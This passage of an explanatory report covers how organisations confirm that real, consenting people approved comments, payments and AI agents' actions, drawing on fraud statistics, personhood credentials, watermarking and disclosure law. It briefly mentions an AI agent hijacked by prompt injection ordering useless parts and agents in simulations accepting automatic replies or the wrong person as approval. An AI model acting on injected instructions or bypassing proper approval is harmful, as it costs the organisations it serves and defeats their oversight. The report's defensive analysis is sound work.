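The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, issued recommendations on public comments in June 2021. It distinguished mass comments, which organised campaigns have long submitted legitimately, from comments written by software and comments falsely attributed to real people. It advised agencies to consider software that groups identical or nearly identical comments, and tools that check whether a human is submitting them. It also said people should be able to ask an agency to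 remove a comment falsely filed in their name, or to take their name off it.

The recommendations are not binding, and they came before language models were widely available. Weiss's 1,001 comments were all different, so software that looks for matching text would have found little to group. Agencies can still sort comments by argument, which works however varied the wording is.

Agencies can't judge a comment by its argument alone when the comment is offered as evidence of what happened. One of Weiss's machine-written comments purported to be from a social worker with more than 35 years' experience and described families losing their medication. A general argument against work requirements is equally good whoever wrote it, but an account like this is worthless as evidence if the families were invented. Agencies therefore have more reason to verify personal testimony that might affect a decision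 than to verify repeated copies of a familiar objection.

Elected officials may also have good reasons to count comments. A representative has reason to care whether 50 or 20,000 constituents object to a new fee, even if they all give the same reason. A board that ignored numbers completely would be harder to deceive but less responsive to the public. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns that fake comments could also erode the government's responsiveness, along with people's trust in it.

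### Who stricter checks would exclude

Every extra check also discourages some genuine participants. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, urban planner Kelly Hickler explains that online comments allow participation by people who cannot easily attend a meeting, such as carers, shift workers and people with disabilities. Some of them would give up if they had to prove their identity, and others would worry about leaks of their personal data. Weiss acknowledges that the puzzles websites use to keep out bots are difficult for some disabled people, and that confirmation codes would end fully anonymous comments.

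Rejecting comments because they look machine-written would be worse. Readers in Weiss's experiment mistook a third of the human comments for machine-written ones, apparently often because of spelling mistakes, poor grammar or stray brackets. A filter based on their judgement would have blocked comments from many real people, particularly those who find writing hard, and let most of the fakes through.

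The same people have the most to gain from AI help with writing. A resident who tells a chatbot about a heating bill, reads the letter it drafts and sends it has given all four elements of consent. If a campaign instead takes the resident's name from a database, the resident has not given all four, even if a human wrote every word. Rules should therefore depend on whether the named person approved the comment rather than on who drafted it.

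A California bill, SB 1159, partly follows this principle. As introduced in February 2026, it would clarify that AI systems are not "persons" or "members of the public" under the state's laws on open meetings and public records. Agencies could then ignore comments that an AI system submitted on its own, but residents who used AI to help them write would still count as members of the public. But the definition would not settle a dispute like the one in Southern California, where the emails bore people's names and the company denied that AI had written them.

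Some services are harder to classify. Planning Magazine describes one in Britain that lets people register their opposition to housing projects, then automatically sends it to every project under review. The person is real and freely chose to object, but may know nothing about a particular project. This is a standing permission like the finance manager's, and a planning officer could reasonably treat it as evidence that the person generally opposes housing projects, but not that they object to the 12 flats in question.

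Agencies can reduce the burden by asking commenters for no more information than a decision requires. Hickler suggests a postcode as a light check, and another planner, Nader Afzalan, suggests verifying people first and then letting them comment anonymously. Proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to one real person, could make that possible on a larger scale. But the three people in Southern California who knew nothing about the emails sent in their names were real, so an agency would also need to know that the credential's holder had approved the comment.

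## Bank payments: deceiving the payer after authentication was strengthened

Banks routinely confirm that a real customer approved a particular payment. Since 2020, European law has generally required them to use strong customer authentication for electronic payments. Customers must identify themselves with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For remote payments, banks also tie the authentication code to the amount and payee, which is called dynamic linking.

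These checks usually prevent a thief who has only a stolen password from emptying an account. But they don't stop authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal deceives the real account holder into sending the money. The account holder passes every check, as the finance manager would when paying Northfield. Banks and regulators count these cases, so payments provide unusually good data on how well deception works against a strong technical control.

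### Fraud with and without strong authentication

Payment fraud in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, totalled €4.2 billion in 2024, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB). The total rose 17% in a year but was still only about 0.002% of the value of all payments.

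Card payments with strong authentication generally had lower fraud rates than those without it. Card fraud rates were also about 17 times higher for payments to recipients outside the EEA, where the law may not require strong authentication, than for domestic payments. Authentication probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because foreign purchases differ from domestic ones in other ways. But if thieves choose foreign shops to avoid authentication, that also suggests it works.

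Among credit transfers, which move money from one bank account to another, authenticated payments had a higher fraud rate than unauthenticated ones. The EBA and ECB say this is probably because banks apply strong authentication to larger or riskier transfers and exempt the safer ones. The same pattern would appear if most of the remaining fraud came from deceived customers, whom authentication is designed to let through. The overall rates aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

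Manipulation of the payer accounted for 65% of the value of credit transfer fraud in 2023 and 74% in 2024. It made up only about 9% of remote card fraud in 2024, where criminals mostly used stolen card details.

### Did criminals switch to deception?

A one-for-one switch from theft to deception in response to stronger authentication can explain only a small part of the growth in deception between 2023 and 2024. Credit transfer fraud rose from about €2.0 billion to €2.5 billion over that period. Applying the shares above, deception grew from about €1.3 billion to €1.9 billion, while all other credit transfer fraud fell only from about €0.71 billion to €0.65 billion, and card fraud rose by 4%. The figures begin in 2022, after the authentication rule took effect, so they cannot show what happened when it was introduced.

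British figures go back further. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade association, separates authorised push payment (APP) fraud from unauthorised remote banking fraud, in which a criminal gets into an account and moves the money.

| Year | Unauthorised remote banking fraud | APP fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £197.3m | £420.7m |
| 2021 | £199.5m | £583.2m |
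| 2022 | £163.1m | £485.2m |
| 2023 | £151.7m | £459.7m |
| 2024 | £143.5m | £484.0m |
| 2025 | £104.4m | £576.4m |

Remote banking fraud and APP fraud both fell between 2021 and 2023, which doesn't fit a simple switch from one to the other. From 2023 to 2025, remote banking fraud fell by £47 million and APP fraud rose by £117 million. Even if the entire £47 million had moved to APP fraud, it would explain only about 40% of the increase.

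The way criminals get around passcodes is better evidence of a link between stronger authentication and deception. UK Finance reports that they persuade customers to reveal one-time passcodes, then use the codes to shop online or to add a stolen card to a digital wallet. Criminals had no reason to ask for passcodes before banks used them, so this form of deception is a response to the control. UK Finance credits passcodes with reducing the average loss from remote card purchase fraud, which fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, although the number of cases reached a record 3.2 million. UK Finance counts fraud using these passcodes as unauthorised because the criminal makes the payment, so the APP figures understate how much fraud relies on deception.

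Stronger authentication therefore changed how some criminals work, but it probably did not cause most of the recent growth in deception. Social media and online marketplaces have also made victims easier to reach. UK Finance found that 66% of authorised push payment (APP) fraud cases in 2025 began online, though these accounted for only 32% of losses.

### Checking the payee's name

Banks once sent transfers using only the account number and bank code, and ignored the name the customer had typed. A payee check shows the customer, before the money leaves, whether that name matches the one on the receiving account. Britain's largest banking groups introduced the check, called Confirmation of Payee, from 2020. It soon covered around 90% of transactions, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study commissioned by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator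 (PSR). Euro-area banks had to offer a similar check by October 2025, too late to affect the European figures above.

The check should help most against what UK Finance calls malicious redirection, where the victim means to pay a genuine person or company but sends the money to a criminal's account. For example, a fraudster might email the manufacturer false bank details for one of its suppliers. The name on the fraudster's account would probably not match the supplier's.

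In malicious payee fraud, the money reaches the account the victim intended, but the reason for paying is false. Northfield belongs in this group. It is a real company with an account in its own name, so the check would show a match, which might even reassure the manager.

The two kinds of fraud have changed as one would expect if the check worked. Malicious redirection fell from over half of APP losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. Losses to malicious payees rose by 35% in 2025 to £437 million, with record highs for purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams. This is only suggestive evidence, because banks were also improving their fraud detection and running public education campaigns, and some investment and romance scams counted in 2025 had begun years earlier.

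### Warnings and delays

Banks also warn customers about payments that look risky. Frontier Economics found that some firms that used to warn about every payment above a fixed amount now choose warnings based on the customer, the value and the suspected type of scam. UK Finance doubts that this helps much against malicious payees, because someone who believes the payee is genuine is likely to continue regardless. Investment and romance scams also tend to start with small payments that don't look unusual. Romance scams averaged 9.7 payments each.

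Warnings are also less effective because fraud is rare. About one European credit transfer in 50,000 is fraudulent. If a bank's software flagged every fraudulent transfer and just 1% of genuine ones, customers would see about 500 false warnings for each correct one. Customers could easily learn to click through the warnings, as approvers do with an AI agent's prompts.

A delay gives the bank time to do more than show a message. Its software holds a suspicious payment until a member of staff has contacted the customer, asked what the payment is for and decided whether to release or refuse it. Since October 2024, British firms have been allowed to hold a payment for up to 72 hours beyond the normal deadline if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Specialist staff told Frontier Economics that they often had to speak to customers directly to get them to reconsider, which they called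 "breaking the spell".

In April 2025, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 returned to their bank because the company wanted another £15,000. A member of staff called the police, who found the roofers waiting outside in a van and arrested them. The call was part of the Banking Protocol, a scheme that trains branch staff to recognise possible victims and alert the police. UK Finance says 12,034 emergency calls made under the scheme in 2025 prevented £58.8 million of losses. The customers had already decided to pay, and the pause helped because it involved someone who had not heard the roofers' story.

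The effect of delays alone is hard to determine. One firm told Frontier Economics that after it began holding risky payments, its losses were about half what it had forecast, but it had also introduced new detection models, clearer warnings and better checks on incoming money. European data on instant transfers, which leave almost no time for a check, is mixed. Over three years, the number of fraudulent instant transfers rose 175% while the number of all instant transfers rose 98%, but the value of fraud grew more slowly than the value of payments.

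Stopping a payment is still much better than trying to get it back. In Britain, the firms that sent the money recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims. Delays also affect legitimate payments, although Frontier Economics found that firms mostly delayed riskier payments, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges or foreign accounts.

### Making payment firms bear the loss

A bank has less reason to pay for controls like these if its customers bear the losses. In the EEA, customers bore about 85% of credit transfer fraud losses in 2024. Many large British banks had refunded victims under a voluntary code, whose members repaid 68% of APP losses in 2023, compared with 17% at other firms.

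In October 2024, the PSR made refunds compulsory:

1. The victim reports the scam to the firm that sent the payment, normally within 13 months.
2. The firm decides whether the claim qualifies. It can refuse if the customer took too little care, for example by ignoring relevant warnings, but not if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam hard to resist.
3. It usually refunds the victim within five business days, up to £85,000, and may deduct up to £100.
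4. The firm that received the money pays half the cost.

If a customer loses £10,000 to a fake seller, each firm pays about £5,000. The fourth step was the biggest change because receiving firms had generally paid nothing before. It gave them a reason to find and close the accounts criminals use to collect and move stolen money.

The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities sending money between UK accounts. A British manufacturer large enough to employ a finance manager would probably not qualify. A bank might also treat Northfield's missing parts as an ordinary commercial dispute, which the rule excludes. According to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, the PSR originally planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected. The lower limit still covers more than 99% of reimbursable claims in full.

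### Did the rule reduce fraud?

Frontier Economics found that the value of APP scams over Britain's main instant payment system was 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of about £73 million a year. Firms refunded 65% of all APP losses, up from 54%. PSR (2026) gives a higher figure, 88% over 18 months, because it counts only claims that firms accepted as eligible.

The fall seems to contradict UK Finance, which reports a 19% rise in APP losses in 2025. Frontier Economics dates each scam by when the victim paid, while UK Finance dates it by when the firm closed the claim. The difference matters most for investment scams, which victims may take 18 months on average to report. Without investment scams, UK Finance's total was almost the same in 2025 (£355 million) as in 2023 (£352 million). That total also includes business payments and transfers abroad, so the fraud that the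 rule covers could still have fallen. Frontier Economics cannot yet say whether investment scams have fallen too.

The PSR's summary attributes the improvement to the rule. Frontier Economics concludes only that the rule was a key driver, because it applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. The best evidence for the rule's effect is that fraud fell most at the firms with the most to lose. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud reduced them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates reduced theirs by at most 23%. Some of this could be chance, because firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to have more normal ones in the next. But interviews also support a causal link. One firm said its chief executive had reviewed its fraud controls because of the new liability, which it called "the main driver behind the investment".

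Criminals may also have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. APP losses on international payments from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million. The cryptocurrency losses were already rising before the rule. Which? also points to a sharp increase in fraudulent transfers between accounts at the same bank, which are outside the scheme.

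The rule costs payment firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year for prevention, claims handling and reporting. Their total spending on refunds did not change, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller loss. Subtracting the yearly costs from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rule also reduced the slow-to-report scams at the same rate but caused all the growth in international fraud, the net result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still expects a net benefit because fraud would probably have grown without the rule. The PSR plans a formal consultation on the policy in December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap*.

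### Does a refund make people careless?

The main objection to compulsory refunds is that people who expect to get their money back will take less care. They might ignore a warning or invent a scam to claim a refund. The PSR sees no sign of a significant change, because over the first 18 months firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care and about 0.2% by number as suspected false claims.

The rejection rate is a poor measure of how careful people are. Firms told Frontier Economics that they find the standard of care hard to apply even when they think a customer was careless. One firm used the standard to reject more than a quarter of its claims, while others never used it. A few firms also suspect that more claims are false than they can prove.

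In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the refund rule, which is a better reason to doubt that refunds have made people careless so far. The rule's first year is therefore also weak evidence of how people will behave once they expect a refund. So far, any drop in caution has been too small to cancel out the firms' improved controls, at least for the kinds of scam that people report quickly.

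### Lessons for approving an agent's actions

Bank payments show on a large scale that confirming the right person and the right action does not stop deception. The EBA (2025) says that manipulation of payers will require new approaches. A company that gives its approvers a trusted display and binding should expect some attackers to focus on deceiving them, just as card thieves began asking for passcodes.

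Delay and liability are promising because neither depends on the deceived person noticing the lie. A waiting period could let a colleague question an agent's request before it takes effect. If the agent's supplier had to share the cost of approvals obtained by deception, it would have a financial reason to build in such delays and look for suspicious patterns. The British rule suggests that firms respond to this kind of pressure. However, the rule applies to banks, which can compare each payment with millions of others and often know something about the receiving account, while a manufacturer with one agent has far less to compare.

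Liability is also easier to assign for payments. Each has an amount, a date and two accounts, so regulators can split a loss equally and cap refunds. If an approver is tricked into letting an agent send customer records to a stranger, the damage is hard to price, and compensation will not make the records private again.

Victims of payment fraud can also see that money is missing, and they have a reason to report it. UK Finance counted 248,070 APP cases in 2025, but there is no comparable count of how often people are deceived into approving AI agents' actions. Without one, a company that introduced a delay could not easily tell whether it had reduced deception or just moved it to actions that nobody was checking.

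## Checking who is really speaking

Bank staff stopped some scams by phoning customers who had already decided to pay. A company can similarly confirm who made a request, in a way the requester does not control, before acting on it. Four kinds of identity defence are meant to do this, each against a different threat.

| Defence | Threat it addresses |
|---|---|
| Confirmation through a second channel | Somebody poses as a person or company the approver already knows |
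| Signed agent credentials | An agent falsely claims to act for someone, or exceeds the authority its owner gave it |
| Proof of personhood | One operator poses as many people |
| Labels and provenance marks | Somebody passes off AI-made media as a recording, or software as a person |

### Calling back on a known number

Suppose one of the manufacturer's existing suppliers emails the finance manager to say that it has changed banks. A second channel is a separate means of contact that the requester does not control. The usual one is a call-back:

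1. The manager ignores any link or phone number in the email.
2. The manager finds a number in a record older than the request, such as the signed contract.
3. The manager dials that number rather than accepting an incoming call, because callers can fake the number on the screen.
4. The manager asks which account the supplier now uses, without reading out the one in the email.
5. The manager changes the payment details only if the answers match.

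A call to the supplier's old number can reveal a hacked mailbox, because the supplier will know whether it has changed banks. Replying to the email to ask "Is this really you?" would achieve nothing, because whoever controls the mailbox will answer yes.

A confirmation can seem much more convincing than the email it confirms and still come from the same source. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) quotes a summary of the best-known case, in which an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million in 2024 after a video call where every other participant was a deepfake. The fraudsters had sent the original message and arranged the call. According to Hong Kong police, the employee had doubted the message until familiar faces appeared on the call.

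The call-back also has to reach the person who supposedly made the request. At Fideuram, the chairman believed the request, so only a call to the chief executive of Intesa Sanpaolo would have exposed the fraud. Criminals also sometimes take over a phone number by persuading the phone company to move it to a new SIM card.

If an AI agent can edit the supplier records, anyone who hijacks it can replace the number that the manager relies on. The company should let the agent read those numbers but not change them.

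The manager has no older record of Northfield to consult. The manager could find a phone number in a company register, but Northfield would answer and truthfully confirm that it had sent the invoice.

### Credentials that tie an agent to its owner

Many agents work through their users' accounts, so a website or supplier cannot tell whether the user or the agent is acting. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends replacing this practice with explicit delegation, in which the agent's access token names both the user who granted authority and the agent that may use it. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), outsiders should be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the specific action.

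The certificates that Rida describes for EU identity wallets would work this way. The manufacturer's certificate could name the company and its purchasing agent, allow orders for parts up to a total of €5,000, and expire at the end of the month. A fraudster's agent that claims to buy for the manufacturer would have no valid certificate to show.

Several refinements apply after the company issues the credential. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials that an agent can narrow but not widen when it passes work to another agent. In other designs, an intermediary keeps the passwords and carries out approved operations itself, so an attacker who hijacks the agent can't steal them from it. If two departments share an agent and one withdraws its authority, the agent can keep working for the other. Someone also has to know who owns each agent, and *AI Identity* (2026)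 cites an industry group that wants a registry with an owner of record for every agent identity.

Payment companies are building similar systems. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's authorisation as a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants authenticate agents. The paper's own protocol also reserves part of the spending limit before a purchase goes ahead. Without that step, two €4,000 orders sent at the same time could both pass a check against a €5,000 limit, because neither would yet appear in the records.

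An agent that has fallen for a prompt injection still holds a valid credential, however, and could order €4,900 of useless parts.

### How proof of personhood works

Agent credentials usually name an owner, but a public forum may want to let people stay anonymous while stopping any one of them from posing as hundreds of people. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a credential that shows only that its holder is a real person. It relies on AI being unable to pass as a person in the physical world or break modern cryptography.

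Before issuing a credential, an organisation such as a government asks for evidence with an offline component, for example an in-person visit or a passport that required one. It then checks that it has not already given this person a credential and places one on their phone. The credential expires or requires periodic re-authentication, which makes a stolen or sold one less useful.

When a website asks for proof of personhood, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The site learns that somebody holds a valid credential and has not already used it there. It recognises returning users by a pseudonym specific to that site. In a typical design, the phone calculates the pseudonym from a secret in the credential and the site's name, so a person always has the same pseudonym on one site and an unrelated one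 on every other. Adler and colleagues require this use to be unlinkable, meaning that the issuer and the websites cannot connect a person's activity across sites even if they pool their records.

Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and Adler and colleagues want several issuers. A single issuer would limit false identities most but would hold too much power. With several, a person can get more than one credential but not an unlimited number.

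People could also attach these credentials to their agents. A marketplace could then verify that an agent represents a real person, and detect that ten agents bidding in an auction share one owner, without learning who the owner is.

### A thousand supporters

Suppose a city council consults residents on a proposal and 1,000 accounts support it. One campaign runs most of those accounts without the council's knowledge. The council then decides to count one account per personhood credential and to accept credentials from a single issuer.

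| Who is behind the accounts | Accounts before the check | Accounts after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with one account each | 120 | 120 |
| 30 residents with three accounts each | 90 | 30 |
| People invented by the campaign | 690 | 0 |
| Real people who rent their credentials to the campaign | 60 | 60 |
| Real people whose AI agents comment for them | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 250 |

The check removes 750 accounts and cuts the campaign's share from 75% to 24%. If the council had accepted three issuers, the 30 residents with several accounts could have kept all 90 accounts.

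The 60 rented credentials pass because each belongs to a real, distinct person. The 40 accounts run by agents pass for the same reason, but their owners may not all have an opinion on the proposal. One resident may have read it and asked an agent to write in support. Another may have told an agent months ago to support anything that sounds good for cyclists, and know nothing about this proposal. The council therefore has between 150 and 190 supporters who formed their own view, and it cannot use the credentials to identify them.

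The campaign could also rent more credentials. In 2023, fraudsters were reportedly selling iris scans from Cambodia for less than $30 each, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem*. The original report didn't establish whether the scans were genuine or had worked. If $30 bought a working credential, replacing all 690 invented people would cost $20,700, and the $4.2 million that the broadband campaign spent in 2017 would have bought 140,000 supporters instead of 8.5 million. A personhood check can therefore make a false crowd much smaller or more expensive, but a well-funded campaign could still afford a crowd large enough to mislead a city council.

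### World ID's record so far

The largest system of this kind is World ID, formerly part of Worldcoin. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded the project. Its main enrolment method uses the Orb, a device that photographs a person's face and eyes. According to World's own account, quoted in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb turns the images into an iris code, checks that the person has not enrolled before, sends the encrypted images to the person's phone and deletes its own copies.

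World ID sign-ups grew from 6 million in July 2024 to about 17.9 million by April 2026, including roughly 1.1 million in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). The same article lists three levels of verification: a selfie, a government identity document and an Orb scan. Each company chooses which to require, so two services using World ID may offer very different protection. Adler and colleagues warn that AI can already fake a selfie with a matching driving licence.

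In October 2026, World ID for Zoom became available to Zoom's business customers. According to Torpey, it compares the Orb's image of a participant, a new selfie and frames from the video call. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears on the participant's picture. This should catch a fraudster who imitates a chief executive's face on video, because the fraudster's own Orb image would not match, but it would not catch someone who shows their own face and falsely claims to be the company's lawyer. A check is valid for 24 hours by default. Employers can extend that to 30 days, which gives someone else more time to misuse the account.

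World is also working with the software companies Okta and Vercel on tools to verify that a real human approved certain actions by AI systems. These tools could prevent an agent from treating an automatic reply as permission, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's simulations. They would not be enough for the agent in *Agents of Chaos* that asked the wrong person to confirm, because that person was also human. Preventing that mistake also requires checking that the person has the authority to approve the action.

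World's system is designed to show that real people are participating, but authorities have repeatedly objected to how it collects their data. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning in May 2024 and called its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". A year later, Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete biometric data collected there, because giving people cryptocurrency in return for their consent had made that consent invalid. The Philippine privacy authority reached a similar conclusion about consent in October 2025 and issued a cease-and-desist order, which World said it would appeal, as Biometric Update reported.

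There have also been signs of credential trading. The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* reports allegations that speculators persuaded people in Cambodia and Kenya to enrol and then sell their World IDs. Worldcoin denied having a problem with black-market iris scans when it spoke to Gizmodo in 2023, although it had detected several hundred cases of fraud.

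### Objections to personhood credentials

Unlinkable use protects people's privacy after they enrol, but they still have to give the issuer sensitive information first. World replies that its code is public and the images stay on the user's phone, but most users cannot check this for themselves. Adler and colleagues add that a dishonest website could trick people into uploading their identity documents by pretending that a credential needs renewing. Their main defence of personhood credentials is that websites overwhelmed by fake accounts may otherwise demand everyone's legal name, which would be worse for privacy. That is a good argument for choosing the credentials over full identification, but not for adding them where a website already works well without either.

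Exclusion is harder to avoid. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. If one in five of the 150 residents who wrote for themselves had no credential, the council's check would remove 30 real supporters. Adler and colleagues recommend other ways to enrol and suggest making credentials optional for basic services. But making the check optional in a consultation would let the 690 invented people back in. The council could avoid silencing anyone by reporting verified and unverified comments separately, though officials might then ignore the unverified ones.

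Credentials also give power to whoever issues them. A hostile government could refuse them to dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could create fake people for its own use while blocking those made by others. Audits and published code make such abuse easier to discover. Competing issuers give people an alternative, but also allow each person more credentials. Torpey also raises a conflict of interest, because one of Altman's companies makes fake video easier to produce while another sells a way to prove that a person is real. Several contributors to the personhood paper worked at OpenAI. The paper discloses Altman's role in both companies and states that it does not endorse World ID.

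Defenses against stolen credentials work better than defenses against sold or rented ones. A victim can report a stolen credential, and a thief will usually fail when the system asks for the owner's face again. But someone who rents out a credential can scan their face whenever the campaign asks. Websites can suspend a credential when they catch it being misused, which limits how often the campaign can use it. But issuers have to replace lost credentials, and if that is too easy, a suspended user can claim a loss and get a new one.

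### Verified people can lie and coordinate

Northfield's director could pass every check described so far, because honest and dishonest suppliers can both prove who they are. The checks also don't show whether people formed their views independently, since no credential records how people came to agree. The 120 residents with one account each might all have read the same misleading leaflet. To find out, the council would have to ask them where they got their information and what they stand to gain.

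Verification makes repeated dishonesty riskier, because websites can exclude a verified person and, if they know the person's name, someone can sue. An anonymous personhood credential allows only exclusion. A fraudster who needs to succeed just once may not mind losing an account, and could even benefit from being verified. Adler and colleagues note that verified statements may gain credibility, so the 60 rented accounts could become more persuasive with a badge.

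### Marks on AI-made media

Provenance marks record how a piece of media was made. Some are added to AI output and others to authentic recordings. According to *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026), Anthropic has announced that future Claude models will watermark their text. The watermark slightly changes the model's choice of words, which leaves a pattern that software can detect but readers cannot. It contains no information about the user. For authentic recordings, a camera can sign a photograph when it takes it, which makes later changes detectable.

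These marks are most useful when somebody presents artificial media as evidence, such as a photograph of Northfield's parts on the warehouse floor. They help less with ordinary messages, since a forged note can be as short as "I've approved the Northfield invoice." The experts who drafted the EU's code of practice on marking set a minimum length of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, because watermarking can harm the quality of very short texts.

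A missing watermark does not show that a person wrote the text. Users of some open models can delete the watermarking step from the code, and other users can alter the output afterwards. A campaign's accounts could also repost what real people have written, leaving no AI-made text to mark.

### Disclosure duties in the EU

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required disclosure since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the law which postponed the Act's high-risk rules left these duties in place. They fall on providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, who use them professionally:

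- Providers must design systems so that people know when they are dealing directly with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers must put machine-readable marks on AI-made text, images, audio and video.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-made text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless somebody has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility.

Providers had until 2 December 2026 to add marks to systems already on the market, and *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) confirms that this grace period has ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

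The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the first duty broadly for agents. An agent that makes bookings, handles correspondence or negotiates contracts must disclose that it is an AI and whom it acts for. It should also identify itself to its own user at key steps, including when it asks for authorisation. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

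The duties would cover some of the Northfield scenarios but not others. If Northfield's agent writes to the manager by itself, its provider must have designed it to disclose that it is an AI. If a person at Northfield generates five customer references and pastes them into emails, the duty to disclose a direct interaction does not apply, because the manager is not dealing directly with the AI. The rule on public-interest text does not apply either, because the references are private. The only remaining duty is to mark the generated text in a machine-readable way, and the manager would need software to find the mark.

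### Impersonation and bot laws in the United States

American law focuses more on deception than on disclosure. Since April 2024, a Federal Trade Commission rule has banned posing as a business or government body in commerce, with or without AI. The agency can seek refunds and civil penalties in court. The rule as adopted did not cover posing as a private individual, which the agency proposed adding in February 2024.

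In the same month, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on telephone calls, so callers who use them generally need the recipient's prior consent. It later fined the political consultant Steve Kramer $6 million over calls that imitated President Biden's voice before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, although it based the fine on rules against faking caller ID. A jury acquitted Kramer of state criminal charges in 2025. The voice ruling covers phone calls and does not clearly apply to a cloned voice in a video meeting.

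State bot laws cover only some kinds of deception by bots. California's law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using an undisclosed bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to promote a sale or influence an election. It could apply to a bot that poses as a satisfied customer to sell Northfield's parts to a Californian company, but not to an agent that presses a software maintainer to accept code, because that involves neither a sale nor an election. Utah's 2024 law, amended in 2025, mainly requires businesses to disclose their use of AI when a consumer clearly asks, with stricter rules for some licensed professions. Maine passed a law in 2025 against chatbots that mislead consumers into thinking they are dealing with a person.

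Adler and colleagues note that bot-disclosure bills introduced in Congress in 2023 would have required people to reveal that they used a bot, but not who was behind it. The bills had not become law when Adler and colleagues wrote. The Commission goes further in its reading of Article 50, asking agents to name the person they act for.

A disclosure duty will not deter a criminal who is prepared to steal €18,400. The EU partly addresses this by placing duties on providers, so a fraudster who uses a mainstream agent may have to work to suppress its disclosure. Those duties don't help if the fraudster runs an open model on their own computer. The manager can therefore treat "I am an AI agent acting for Northfield" as useful information, but should not assume that a person is writing when there is no such statement.

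## Limiting what one persuaded or deceived person can authorise

An approver can know who sent a request and still believe a false story about it. A company can prepare for this by limiting how much harm one mistaken approval can do.

### Dividing the decision

Separation of duties divides a task so that no single person can complete it. Saltzer and Schroeder included a version among their 1975 design principles and compared it to a safe-deposit box that opens only with two keys. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson described how businesses apply the idea to purchases. Different people order the goods, record their arrival and authorise payment, and the payment goes ahead only if the records match.

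Under this system, the finance manager might believe the story about urgent parts, but the payment to Northfield would not go through because the warehouse had no record of a delivery. Northfield would also have to deceive the buyer and the warehouse staff, and the staff can check the shelves for the parts.

An AI agent can undo this protection if it can create the order, log the delivery and request the payment, because the three records will match even though one source wrote them all. The company should therefore let the agent write to only one of these records.

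### The value of a second reviewer

A simpler arrangement requires two people to approve the same request. If each reviewer approves 20% of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of harmful requests (0.2 × 0.2) get both approvals.

The share of harmful requests that get past both reviewers rises sharply if they rely on the same AI summary. Suppose the summary omits the one revealing fact in 15% of harmful requests, and both reviewers approve all of those. If each reviewer's overall error rate is still 20%, each must wrongly approve about 5.9% of the rest. Even if those remaining errors are independent, 15.3% of harmful requests get past both reviewers (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059²). If both simply follow the summary, 20% do, the same as with one reviewer.

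People may also take less care when they know someone else will check. If sharing the job raised each reviewer's error rate to 45%, two independent reviewers would together let through about 20%, the same as one careful reviewer.

Hospitals have had trouble keeping double checks independent. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving medicines to children in Australia. Where the rules required two nurses to check a medicine, only 1% of doses received an independent second check. For 93%, the first nurse gave the second information that could influence the check. Errors were not significantly less common after these double checks than when nurses skipped them. The study was observational, so nurses may have skipped checks on easier cases, which could hide a benefit of checking, but it still suggests that a second signature is poor evidence of an independent check.

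A second reviewer is more useful if they have different information from the first. Suppose a finance manager wrongly approves 20% of false delivery claims, and a warehouse worker who looks for the parts would miss 10%. If their errors were independent, requiring both to approve would let through 2%. The worker doesn't need to be good at resisting persuasion, because they never received the persuasive message.

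The two reviewers are more likely to judge independently if the company sends the second reviewer the invoice and the delivery record without the agent's summary. Both reviewers should also record a decision before they talk to each other, so that a persuaded reviewer cannot influence the other's decision.

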